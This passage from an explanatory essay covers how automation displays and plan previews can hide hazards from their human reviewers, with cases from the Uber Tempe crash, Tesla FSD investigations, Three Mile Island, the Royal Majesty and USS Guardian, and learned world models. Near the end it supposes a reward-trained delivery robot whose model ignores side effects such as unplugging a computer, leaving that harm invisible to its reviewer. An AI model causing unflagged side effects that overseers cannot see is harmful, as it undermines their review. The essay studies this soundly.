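Uber was able to draw such things, but the person responsible for catching the software's mistakes in the Tempe car had a map instead. The preliminary report includes a picture from Uber's playback of the log at about 1.3 seconds before impact, with the mapped lanes, the distance ahead and the car's path laid over the scene. Uber has also described a web-based tool that its engineers used to replay vehicle logs, including the perception and prediction stages. Some earlier Uber cars even had a screen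 in the back that showed passengers a view of the surroundings, according to Popular Science's *We Got Behind The Wheel Of Uber's Self-Driving Car*.

The records do not support the early idea that a display played a part in the crash. Jalopnik's *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber* suggested that the operator might have been looking at a monitor showing what the car "sees", and she told investigators that she had been watching the system's interface. But the tablet had presented nothing that required her input since she switched the automation back on 19 minutes before the crash, and she had not touched it. Her personal phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

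Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about 6 seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted 5 seconds, until about the time the software recognized the emergency. All the reassuring pictures in the table would have appeared and disappeared while she was looking away.

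This makes the crash imperfect evidence about previews. The car did not show one, and the operator was not watching the road or the tablet. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and its lack of measures against complacency, the decline in attention that researchers have found in many people who monitor reliable machines. If she had been looking at a preview, she might have noticed the sideways movement, trusted the clear lane, or looked up. We can't tell which from the log, but it does show that for four seconds a preview drawn faithfully from this model would have contained no predicted collision.

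Until the autumn of 2017, the car would have carried a second person. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes a "co-pilot" who identified abnormal driving, called out road signs, talked to the operations centre, and used a laptop to monitor the car's path and record notable events. Uber then gave the note-taking to the driver, reasoning that the tablet had made it simple enough for one person. This change let Uber put more cars on the road, but the NTSB concluded that it had removed a safeguard and added to the remaining operator's work. A second person could also have looked at the road directly and might have seen things the laptop did not show.

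### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

The SUV also had Volvo's factory-installed City Safety system, which used its own radar and camera to warn the driver of an impending collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and braked if the driver did nothing. City Safety worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically when Uber's software took control.

Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons for disabling Volvo's system while Uber's was driving. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to decide which system should take priority if both sent it a command. Neither reason concerned the quality of Volvo's system. Disabling it left the car with a single automated account of what was in the road, and that account was wrong.

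Volvo later simulated what its system would have done. Because nobody knew Herzberg's exact movements, the company made 20 variations of her walking speed and angle, based on the video. In the simulation the system detected that she was on a collision path at 50 metres, sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no reaction from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations, because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

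At 2.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software modelled a cyclist travelling along the next lane and a clear road ahead, while Volvo's simulated system predicted that the car was about to hit a person. An operator who heard a warning while a preview showed an empty lane would have had a reason to look up.

The 17 avoided collisions are probably close to a best case. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. According to the NTSB, the system could avoid or reduce collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was going 43.8 mph 1.5 seconds before impact. Independent tests partly support the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car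 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP, another Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by disabling Volvo's system without replacing all its abilities. It said the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

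### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed both of the rules that had kept the software from predicting Herzberg's path. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Either change might have helped the software detect the danger earlier. Keeping the positions is the more general fix because it works even when the label is wrong, whereas the new goal helps only if the software has recognized a pedestrian.

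Uber also removed the one-second suppression, allowed braking force to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard to lessen a collision it could no longer avoid. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it had tested this only at up to 25 mph, and Herzberg was killed on a road with a 45 mph limit.

Volvo's system now stayed on during automated driving. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, and the two companies agreed on when each system would control the brakes. These changes resolved both original obstacles within nine months. Uber's internal audit had recommended an independent automatic braking system for testing and a formal review of any change to the operator's display.

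Two people again rode in each car. Uber ATG's *Public Safety Officials and First Responders' Guide* (2019) describes a pilot who concentrates on driving safely and a co-pilot who monitors the system on a laptop. If the pilot looked away from the road for several seconds, a camera system now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started braking in time to prevent the collision. A preview drawn from that model would have shown a pedestrian walking into the lane while the car was still far enough away to stop. But Uber ran the test itself, the software included changes beyond those described here,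 and the engineers knew by then which kind of movement their model had been missing.

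## What driver-assistance screens draw and what they leave out

The tablet in the Tempe car showed a route but no traffic. Many cars now on sale show the vehicles and pedestrians the software has detected, the lane markings, and often the car's planned path. The driver sees this display while the car is moving, and nobody approves the plan in advance.

Most of these cars have Level 2 automation, which means the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The reviewer is therefore an ordinary motorist, who may look at the real lane less carefully if the screen shows it as empty.

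### From a detection to an icon

Suppose a car is driving on a motorway at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). Ten times a second, its software searches the camera images and lists what it detects. Each entry has a position, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Four more steps determine which entries become icons. Makers rarely publish the settings for these steps, so the numbers here are invented.

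The software can only draw classes that its designers have given it a picture for. In this car, those are cars, lorries, motorcycles, bicycles, pedestrians and traffic cones. For anything else, such as a mattress that has fallen off a van, the designers could have the software leave it out, draw a plain block, or use the nearest class. Leaving it out shows the driver an empty road. Using the nearest class shows an icon with the wrong size and the wrong expected behaviour, as happened with the labels in the Tempe log. If the training images contained no mattresses, the detector may not report anything, in which case the software cannot draw even a block.

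Next, the software discards any detection with a confidence score below 0.5, because shadows, reflections and road signs all produce false detections. In clear air, a motorcycle 60 metres ahead scores 0.8 and appears on the screen. In fog, the detector still finds the same motorcycle at the same distance but scores it 0.4, so the software discards it and the screen shows an empty lane. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would bring back the motorcycle along with many shadows, and a car that brakes for shadows can be hit from behind.

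A detection that comes and goes would make its icon blink, so the software also has a persistence filter. It draws an object only after the object has passed the threshold in several frames in a row. If the chance of passing in any one frame is $p$ and the filter requires $k$ frames in a row, the average number of frames before the icon appears is

$$N = \frac{p^{-k} - 1}{1 - p}$$

With $k = 5$ and $p = 0.9$, the formula gives an average of 6.9 frames, or 0.7 seconds, in which the car travels 21 metres. If fog reduces $p$ to 0.5, the average is 62 frames, or 6.2 seconds, and the car travels 186 metres. The formula treats the frames as independent, but misses come in runs and detection gets easier as the car approaches. Real delays will therefore differ, though the same filter can still cause a much longer delay in fog than in clear air.

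Persistence filters often also keep an icon on the screen for a moment after the detections stop. This makes the picture steadier, but the screen may still show the car ahead when the software no longer detects it, at a position the software has only estimated.

Finally, the screen is small, so the designers draw only objects within, say, 80 metres. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs 109 metres to stop. A driver relying on the screen would therefore see the icon for a lorry broken down in the lane 29 metres too late to stop in time.

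The driver sees the same empty lane whether the software removes the lorry before the list reaches the planner or removes it only from the display. In the first case, the planner also has an empty lane, and the lorry is an unrepresented hazard. In the second, the planner still has the lorry and may already be slowing the car down.

### The Mercedes experiment

An experiment for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, tested how well people understand this kind of absence. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's position in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. The car had lane centring, which steers, and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind a vehicle ahead. The instrument cluster behind the steering wheel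 showed what the two features were doing, in either a simple or a complex layout. Half of the participants first received a short orientation to the display. After each video, the researchers asked participants about the scene.

Training made participants better at recognizing when lane centring was temporarily inactive and at understanding why. Neither training nor the layout affected whether they recognized that the cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead, or that it had at first failed to detect one.

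Training made little difference in either cruise control result, but for different reasons. According to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*, almost everyone understood when the system had detected a vehicle, so training had little room to improve the score. When a vehicle was still beyond the system's range, most participants struggled to understand what was happening, with or without training. The orientation had taught trained participants what the icons meant, but here the important fact was that an icon was missing. Mueller and colleagues similarly conclude that basic training helps people notice notifications that may require them to act, but not displays of continuing status.

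This happened in fairly favourable conditions, since the videos showed the road as well as the display and participants knew that questions would follow. They were not driving, though, so the experiment measured understanding and can't show how often a real driver would have braked too late. It also tested only one car, although AASHTO Journal describes its display as typical of those from other makers.

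IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers need to be ready to brake when a hill or curve keeps the system from detecting a vehicle, and that manufacturers should find a better way to alert drivers who miss such lapses. This is difficult because a system cannot warn the driver about a vehicle it has not detected. It can warn only about conditions in which it is likely to miss things, such as a bend, the top of a hill, or fog.

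### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it developed a "degradation detection system", software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and alert the driver.

Such an alert would be valuable because a clear picture can look the same in fog even when the risk is much higher, as in the invented road figures. A working degradation alert would tell the driver that the risk was higher, though it could not point to the hidden hazard.

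The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether Tesla's alert works. It opened the case in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash.

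Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In these crashes too, FSD either did not detect that its vision had deteriorated or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each one, it had also lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it.

These two failures would probably look different to the driver. If FSD never detected the vehicle, a screen drawn from its detections would have shown an open lane throughout. If FSD lost track of it, an icon would have vanished from the lane ahead, perhaps after a short delay, and a driver watching the screen might have noticed. NHTSA's summary doesn't describe what any of the screens showed.

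Tesla began developing an update to the degradation system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In April 2025 Tesla announced a method of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. That claim does not cover fog or dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

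The total of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. On 18 March 2026, the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The agency's opening summary for that analysis (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, adds six more recent incidents for review, and extends its concern to the updated version of the degradation system.

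### A quieter alert, and a request for the missing pictures

In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. This made the alert less noticeable, because a driver looking at the road can hear a chime but has to look at the screen to see a yellow message. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and what tests it ran on drivers' ability to recognize the need to intervene.

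The public record does not contain Tesla's reasons. One plausible reason is that drivers learn to ignore an alert that sounds too often. Choosing a confidence threshold involves the same trade-off. The letter addresses it by requesting counts of correct and false detections for the software that recognizes poor visibility, along with information on any loss of safety from changes Tesla made to reduce false braking.

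NHTSA also asks for several of the settings assumed in the motorway example, including the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The two distances matter separately because a screen that draws only classified objects will leave out anything the car has detected but not yet classified. The agency also asks what confidence value triggers each alert, whether the driver can swipe the alert away, and which conditions the system cannot recognize at all. Its list of alerts includes a "non-driver facing" category, which suggests that the car may record a degraded state without telling the driver.

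For each crash, NHTSA has asked for three kinds of picture:

- video from the car, with and without annotations
- simulated recreations of what the in-car screen would have displayed just before and during the crash
- drawings of the planned path, including the relevant road users

Unlike the Tempe car, these cars had screens that drew their surroundings, so investigators can ask the maker to recreate what the driver could have seen. They could then compare the video, the recreated screen and the plan to see which ones omit a vehicle. A vehicle visible in the video but missing from both the screen and the plan would be a hazard the system failed to represent. A vehicle that appears in the plan but not on the screen would suggest a fault in the display.

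Tesla's full response was due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one for the recreations. The August deadline still applied to the question about the red and yellow alert. Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and the company can ask the agency to treat them as confidential. After a crash on 13 October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the analysis as under way.

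A Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* on three other crashes, all fatal, in which federal records listed one of Tesla's systems as engaged. They noted that redactions in those records limit what the public can learn.

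An attentive driver can see fog without an alert but may not know how badly it affects the cameras. Glare may affect a camera more than a person who can lower a sun visor, or less. This weakens a reply Tesla could make, that the screen is not a safety device. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that the company says its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. But NHTSA's letter suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

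Tesla's publicity may have added to the confusion. NHTSA asks the company to justify public statements that include the post "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that has less reason to doubt an empty lane on the screen.

### When the picture and the steering come from different outputs

In the systems described so far, the planner and the screen use the same list of objects. Some newer systems are instead end-to-end, meaning that a neural network trained on recordings of driving turns camera images into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla has described FSD this way since version 12, which reached many customers in early 2024.

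A network like this can drive without producing the list of cars and pedestrians that the screen needs for its display. Engineers can get that list by adding a second output to the network and training it to label objects, or by running a separate detection network on the same images. In either case, the steering may not depend on the objects that the driver sees on the screen. Tesla does not appear to have published how the icons on its screen relate to the output that steers the car.

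Let $x$ be the camera images, $d$ the detected objects, $\pi$ the plan and $v$ the picture on the screen. In an end-to-end system,

$$d = f(x), \qquad \pi = g(x), \qquad v = h(d, \pi)$$

In the office example the plan was a function of the same model that the tablet displayed. Here $g$ takes the images directly, so $d$ and $\pi$ can disagree. There are four possible combinations for any hazard on the road:

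| | The plan responds to the hazard | The plan does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| **The screen shows the hazard** | The car slows for a visible icon | The car drives towards an icon that the driver assumes it will avoid |
| **The screen does not show it** | The car brakes for no apparent reason | The lane looks empty and the car drives on |

When the screen and the planner use the same list of detected objects, an icon shows that the hazard at least reached the planner. In an end-to-end system, an icon shows only that the labelling output found the hazard. This creates a new risk that the planner misses a hazard the screen shows, and the driver may wait too long for the car to brake. The reverse case, where the car responds to a hazard the screen leaves out, is safer at first, but a driver who sees an empty lane and feels the car slow down may press the accelerator.

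Drawing the planned path helps somewhat, because the path comes from the output that steers. The driver can see a disagreement if the line runs straight through an icon, and has reason to look at an empty patch of road if the line bends around it. A screen that shows both the path and the object list can therefore contain more information than one that shows only the object list. It still can't contain more information about the road than the cameras recorded, by the data-processing inequality. If fog has completely hidden a lorry from the cameras, neither the path nor the object list can reveal it.

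End-to-end driving also makes crashes harder to explain. The Tempe log was useful because the planner had acted on the labels and paths in it. A log of the objects drawn on an end-to-end car's screen might describe things that had no influence on the steering.

NHTSA encountered a possible gap between screen and plan in a separate investigation of traffic violations involving FSD. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) cites 18 complaints and one media report alleging that cars failed to stop fully or stay stopped at red lights, or that FSD failed to detect and display the correct signal. Some drivers also complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. The agency identified six crashes in which a car with FSD engaged had entered a junction against a red light.

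These are allegations, and they could describe different faults. If the screen showed a green light when the real one was red, the perception software had probably made a mistake, and the driver could have spotted it by looking up. If the screen correctly showed red and the car drove on anyway, the fault lay in the plan or in the connection between perception and planning. At least some of the cars in the six crashes appeared to stop completely before moving off, so they may have responded to the red light at first.

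In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla in this second case, NHTSA requests information that would separate these possibilities. For each crash, it asks for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with separate entries for how the system classified the signal, what it displayed to the driver, what it planned to do, and how it indicated that plan. It also asks Tesla to describe any "conflicts between system indications and planned driving responses". The request means that NHTSA is no longer assuming that the screen shows what the car is acting on, though it doesn't establish that such conflicts occurred.

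## Instruments that report what the automation believes

Displays in power stations and ships hid dangers long before displays in cars did. Official investigators examined three accidents involving such displays, at a nuclear plant in 1979, on a cruise ship in 1995 and on a US Navy minesweeper in 2013. In all three, the people in charge trusted an instrument that was wrong about one important fact, even though other evidence contradicted it.

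### Three Mile Island: a lamp wired to a command

Early on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania shut down automatically after a pump failure. Pressure rose in the water that cools the core, and a relief valve opened as designed to let some of the water out. When the pressure dropped again, the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

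The control room had an indicator lamp for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, found that the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The lamp would have looked the same if the valve had closed.

Other instruments did show a difference. According to BTW Media, the drain pipe beyond the valve was hotter than normal, water was collecting in the sump of the reactor building, radiation there was rising, and the cooling water pressure kept falling. Even so, about two hours and twenty-two minutes passed before the operators stopped the leak by closing a second valve on the same line.

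Each of these signs was indirect, and some had an innocent explanation. Operators testified that the drain pipe had often run hot before the accident because a valve was leaking slightly. It was also hard to notice anything unusual in the control room. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit. Inspectors found many instruments out of calibration, and a maintenance tag had covered the lamp for a valve in the emergency water supply. The Commission also blamed the operators' training, which had not prepared them for a leak like this one.

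A second instrument misled the operators even though its reading was accurate. The gauge for the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, showed a high water level, so the operators concluded that the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency pumps. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system, and the core was losing the water that covered it. About half of the core melted in what the Commission thought should have been a minor incident.

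The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required plants to show the actual position of relief and safety valves in the control room, as its *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records. A sensor can detect an open valve by the noise of escaping steam. *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980), from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, covers this method. A lamp connected to such a sensor would have stayed on while the valve was stuck open, whatever command the control system had sent.

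### Royal Majesty: an estimate that looked like a measurement

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its officers followed the voyage on a radar screen with a map overlay showing the planned track, the buoys along the route and the ship's position. This live plan preview showed the ship on course all the way. At 10:25 p.m. on 10 June, the ship ran onto a shoal off Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

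The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a cable on the roof of the bridge that separated from the GPS antenna about an hour after the ship left port. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which calculates each new position from the last known one using the ship's speed and compass heading. That calculation ignored the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The ship drifted only about half a mile an hour on average, but it did so for some 34 hours.

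The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, and from then on its screen, about three inches high, displayed the codes "SOL" (no satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning). It also closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. In the data it sent to the autopilot, it changed a code from "valid" to "invalid".

The autopilot did not read that code. Its manufacturer, STN Atlas, expected a receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop sending, or repeat the same position. Instead, the receiver sent believable, steadily changing positions, still with the GPS prefix. The industry's data standard had a separate message type for dead-reckoned positions, but the receiver did not use it. During construction, STN Atlas expected a different radio system to take over if GPS failed, and nobody had told the company about the dead-reckoning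 mode.

The autopilot steered to keep the position it received on the planned track, so the radar screen showed the ship within 200 metres of the track no matter how far the real ship had drifted. The gap on the screen between the ship and the track measured how well the autopilot was following its input, not how far the ship was from the traffic lanes.

To catch bad position data, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning calculation and sounded an alarm if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This was a useful check on satellite data. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log, so they produced matching positions. The alarm never sounded, even though the ship ended up more than 30 kilometres from its displayed position.

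The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. When the master compared the chart with the radar map, the two matched because both used the position from that receiver.

Loran-C, another navigation system on the bridge, used radio signals from stations on land. It gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The second officer, who was on watch at the grounding, testified that he regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed and did not use it to check GPS. The chief officer, on the watch before, said he had compared the two at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the drift, which at the average rate would have reached about 14 miles by then. Investigators concluded that the officers had not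 been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

Some of the contrary evidence seemed to confirm the display. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar target close to where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles away and happened to appear at the expected time and bearing. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye. When the master asked whether the ship had passed the entrance buoy, the chief officer said it had, without mentioning that he had seen it only on radar.

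Two hours later, a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship and gave a position far from the traffic lanes. The call might have alerted the second officer, if he heard it, but the position was about 17 miles from where he believed his ship was. He had little reason to think the call was for him, and the NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond.

He had less excuse for ignoring later signs. The lookouts reported high red lights, which were radio towers on Nantucket that ships in the traffic lanes generally cannot see. He did not see the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action. He had set his radar to a six-mile range, and the 12-mile setting would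 have shown him the island. The depth alarm was still at zero, the harbour setting. Its usual setting of three metres could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the ship hit the shoal.

The officers had reasons to trust the map. GPS had worked well on the ship for years, and earlier signal problems had made the radar map jump around and usually set off the alarm, so the crew learned to associate bad GPS data with a jumping map. After the cable came loose, the map moved smoothly for a day and a half. The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen the codes, even though they had been reading coordinates from the same small screen. The NTSB thought they had come to rely on the alarm instead of checking the receiver. It mainly blamed this overreliance, poor training and design, and the second officer's failure to act.

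### USS Guardian: a reef in the wrong place

The Royal Majesty had a correct map but the wrong position for the ship, whereas the minesweeper USS Guardian had an incorrect map. The Guardian ran aground on Tubbataha Reef, in the Sulu Sea off the Philippines, on 17 January 2013. Two days later, the U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Guardian Grounding Investigation To Include Faulty Chart Data* (2013) disclosed that the Navy's digital chart had misplaced the reef. KPBS's *Clues Emerge As To Why USS Guardian Ran Aground* (2013) cites a Navy Times report that put the error at eight nautical miles.

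A navigator plans a route by drawing a line on a chart and checking that it stays clear of hazards. The line is a plan preview, which the crew approves before the voyage. Its distance from a reef depends on where the chart puts the reef, and even a perfect satellite fix during the voyage cannot correct the reef's charted position. Suppose a route passes five miles from a reef on a chart that misplaces the reef by eight miles. Depending on the direction of the error, the ship could pass 13 miles from the real reef or sail straight over it. Checking the route again on the same chart would still show a clearance of five miles.

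The crew had other evidence, but according to the U.S. Pacific Fleet's account of the investigation, the watch team disregarded visual cues, electronic cues and alarms in the hours before the grounding. Admiral Cecil Haney, the fleet's commander, blamed a lack of leadership for this and said the crew had relied on inaccurate digital charts both to plan the route and to follow it. USNI News' *Document* (2013) reproduces findings that the grounding was "wholly preventable" and resulted from a chain of errors that the crew could have broken at any point. The investigators therefore treated the bad chart as one of several errors and did not accept it as an excuse.

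The Navy first addressed the source of the information. The day after the grounding, it told ships using similar electronic charts to operate with caution and check those charts against paper ones, which it considered accurate.

### Command, estimate, stored data and measurement

The three crews were looking at different kinds of information, and each kind can go wrong in its own way:

| Kind of information | Example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
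|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The relief valve lamp | The control system sent a signal | Whether the valve moved |
| Estimate | The Royal Majesty's position on the radar map | Where the ship would be without wind or current | Where the ship is |
| Stored data | The reef on the Guardian's chart | What the chart's makers recorded | Whether the record is correct |
| Measurement | The temperature of the drain pipe | What a sensor registered at that moment | What caused the reading |

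The categories overlap a little, since a GPS receiver also calculates its position from radio signals. One way to separate them is to ask whether the display would change if the fact changed. When wind pushes a ship sideways, a satellite position shows the drift but a dead-reckoned one does not. A lamp wired to the command does not change when the valve sticks, and a reef's position on the chart does not depend on where the reef really is. A display that passes this test can still mislead, as the pressurizer gauge did, because people may draw the wrong conclusion from a correct reading.

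Displays often draw all four kinds of information in the same style. On a car's screen, for example, the icon for another vehicle may stay for a moment after the software loses track of it, so an estimate looks like a measurement. Some cockpit displays draw terrain from a stored database. A good design rule is that a display should label which kind of information it is showing, and that the label should be passed to every other system that uses the information. The Royal Majesty's receiver followed the first half of the rule by showing "DR" on its own screen, but the label did not reach the autopilot or the radar map, where the officers were looking. Later versions of the marine data standard added a one-letter code to position messages, with E for an estimated position.

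People can overlook a label, as they did with "DR", so it helps to make the change from a measured position to an estimated one hard to miss. An alarm can do that, but in the control room at Three Mile Island, operators would have had to notice it among 52 others.

A label also has to distinguish some cases from others. Everything on a nautical chart is stored data, so writing "stored" beside the misplaced Tubbataha Reef would not have distinguished it from reefs in the right place. The date and source of each survey would be more useful because they can differ from reef to reef.

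The designer of the delivery robot's tablet could likewise use different styles for the intended route, the robot's estimated position, the measured desks and the stored mark for the top stair. This would give the receptionist a reason to be careful near the stairs, where the clearance on the screen depends on both the estimated position and the stored mark.

Shading the floor the lidar has not observed would help less with the step by the windows. The lidar does not measure the floor anywhere in the office, so the shading would cover every open area, including the safe ones.

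## What learned world models leave out of predicted consequences

Programmers wrote the delivery robot's grid by hand, so anyone who reads the code can list what it records. For a learned world model, engineers choose a training goal, usually to reduce the model's prediction error, and a computer adjusts millions of internal settings toward that goal. The finished model keeps the facts that helped with that goal and may drop others, and the engineers get no list of what it kept or dropped.

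Suppose the office buys a new delivery robot with a camera and a learned world model, and a thin power cable runs across the strip of floor by the windows to the receptionist's computer. Whether the model represents the cable depends on the training goal.

### Models that rebuild the image

One family of models learns by compressing each camera image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilding the image from that list. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which learns compressed representations this way and also predicts future representations and rewards. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) writes the rebuilding part of the training goal as

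$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = -\ln p_\phi(x_t \mid z_t, h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at time $t$, $z_t$ is its compressed version and $h_t$ is a running memory of earlier steps. The number is small when the model gives a high probability to the image the camera recorded. In the simplest case, it amounts to the sum of the squared errors of all the pixels.

A thin cable has little influence on the sum of squared pixel errors. Suppose the image is 256 by 256 pixels and the cable covers 60 of them. If the model leaves the cable out, each of those pixels is wrong by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the squared errors add up to 15. A carpet in the same image covers 40,000 pixels. If the model smooths away the weave and gets each of those pixels wrong by 0.03, the squared errors add up to 36. A model that can represent only one of the two has a lower total error if it learns the weave.

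*Dreaming* (2020) shows that small or thin objects that matter to a task can be missing from their correct positions in the reconstructed image, a problem it calls "object vanishing." *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) reports that Dreamer sometimes misses information it needs for the task when the image contains visual distractions, because it has to model those too.

Later versions are much more capable but still incomplete. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. The paper calls its world model "far from a full clone of the game", mainly because the model has a short memory and imprecisely predicts the items a player is carrying.

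### Models that predict only the score

The game-playing program MuZero has a narrower training goal. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict the immediate reward, the value (the score it can expect from that point on) and the policy (the moves its search would favour). Leaving out a term that keeps the settings small, the loss adds up the errors in these three predictions over $K$ imagined steps:

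$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left( l^r + l^v + l^p \right)$$

This sum does not require the hidden state, the program's internal description of the position, to match the real state of the game or to contain enough information to rebuild the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model has far less to maintain and predict.

Suppose a delivery robot learned this way and earned one point per delivered parcel. It would earn the same point whether or not it had just unplugged an office computer, so no training error would push its model to distinguish the two cases. If the receptionist had deducted ten points whenever the robot unplugged something, training would have strongly pushed the model to keep track of the cable, however few pixels it covered.

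One advantage of plan previews is that a reviewer can reject a plan because of a consequence that the objective ignores. A model like MuZero may also leave that consequence out of its predictions, in which case the preview has the same flaw as the objective and the reviewer loses this advantage.

### Models that predict features

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts features instead of pixels or scores. Features are lists of numbers that a program called an encoder computes from an image. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They removed patches from each clip and had a second program, the predictor, predict the features of the missing patches. In simplified form, training minimizes

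$$\left\| P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\|_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with patches removed, $y$ is the whole clip, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

Because the encoder also helps to produce the target that a JEPA is trained to predict, it can lower the prediction error by leaving out unpredictable details. Assran and colleagues intend this, and their example is the precise location of each blade of grass in a field, which a JEPA can leave out but a model that generates pixels has to predict.

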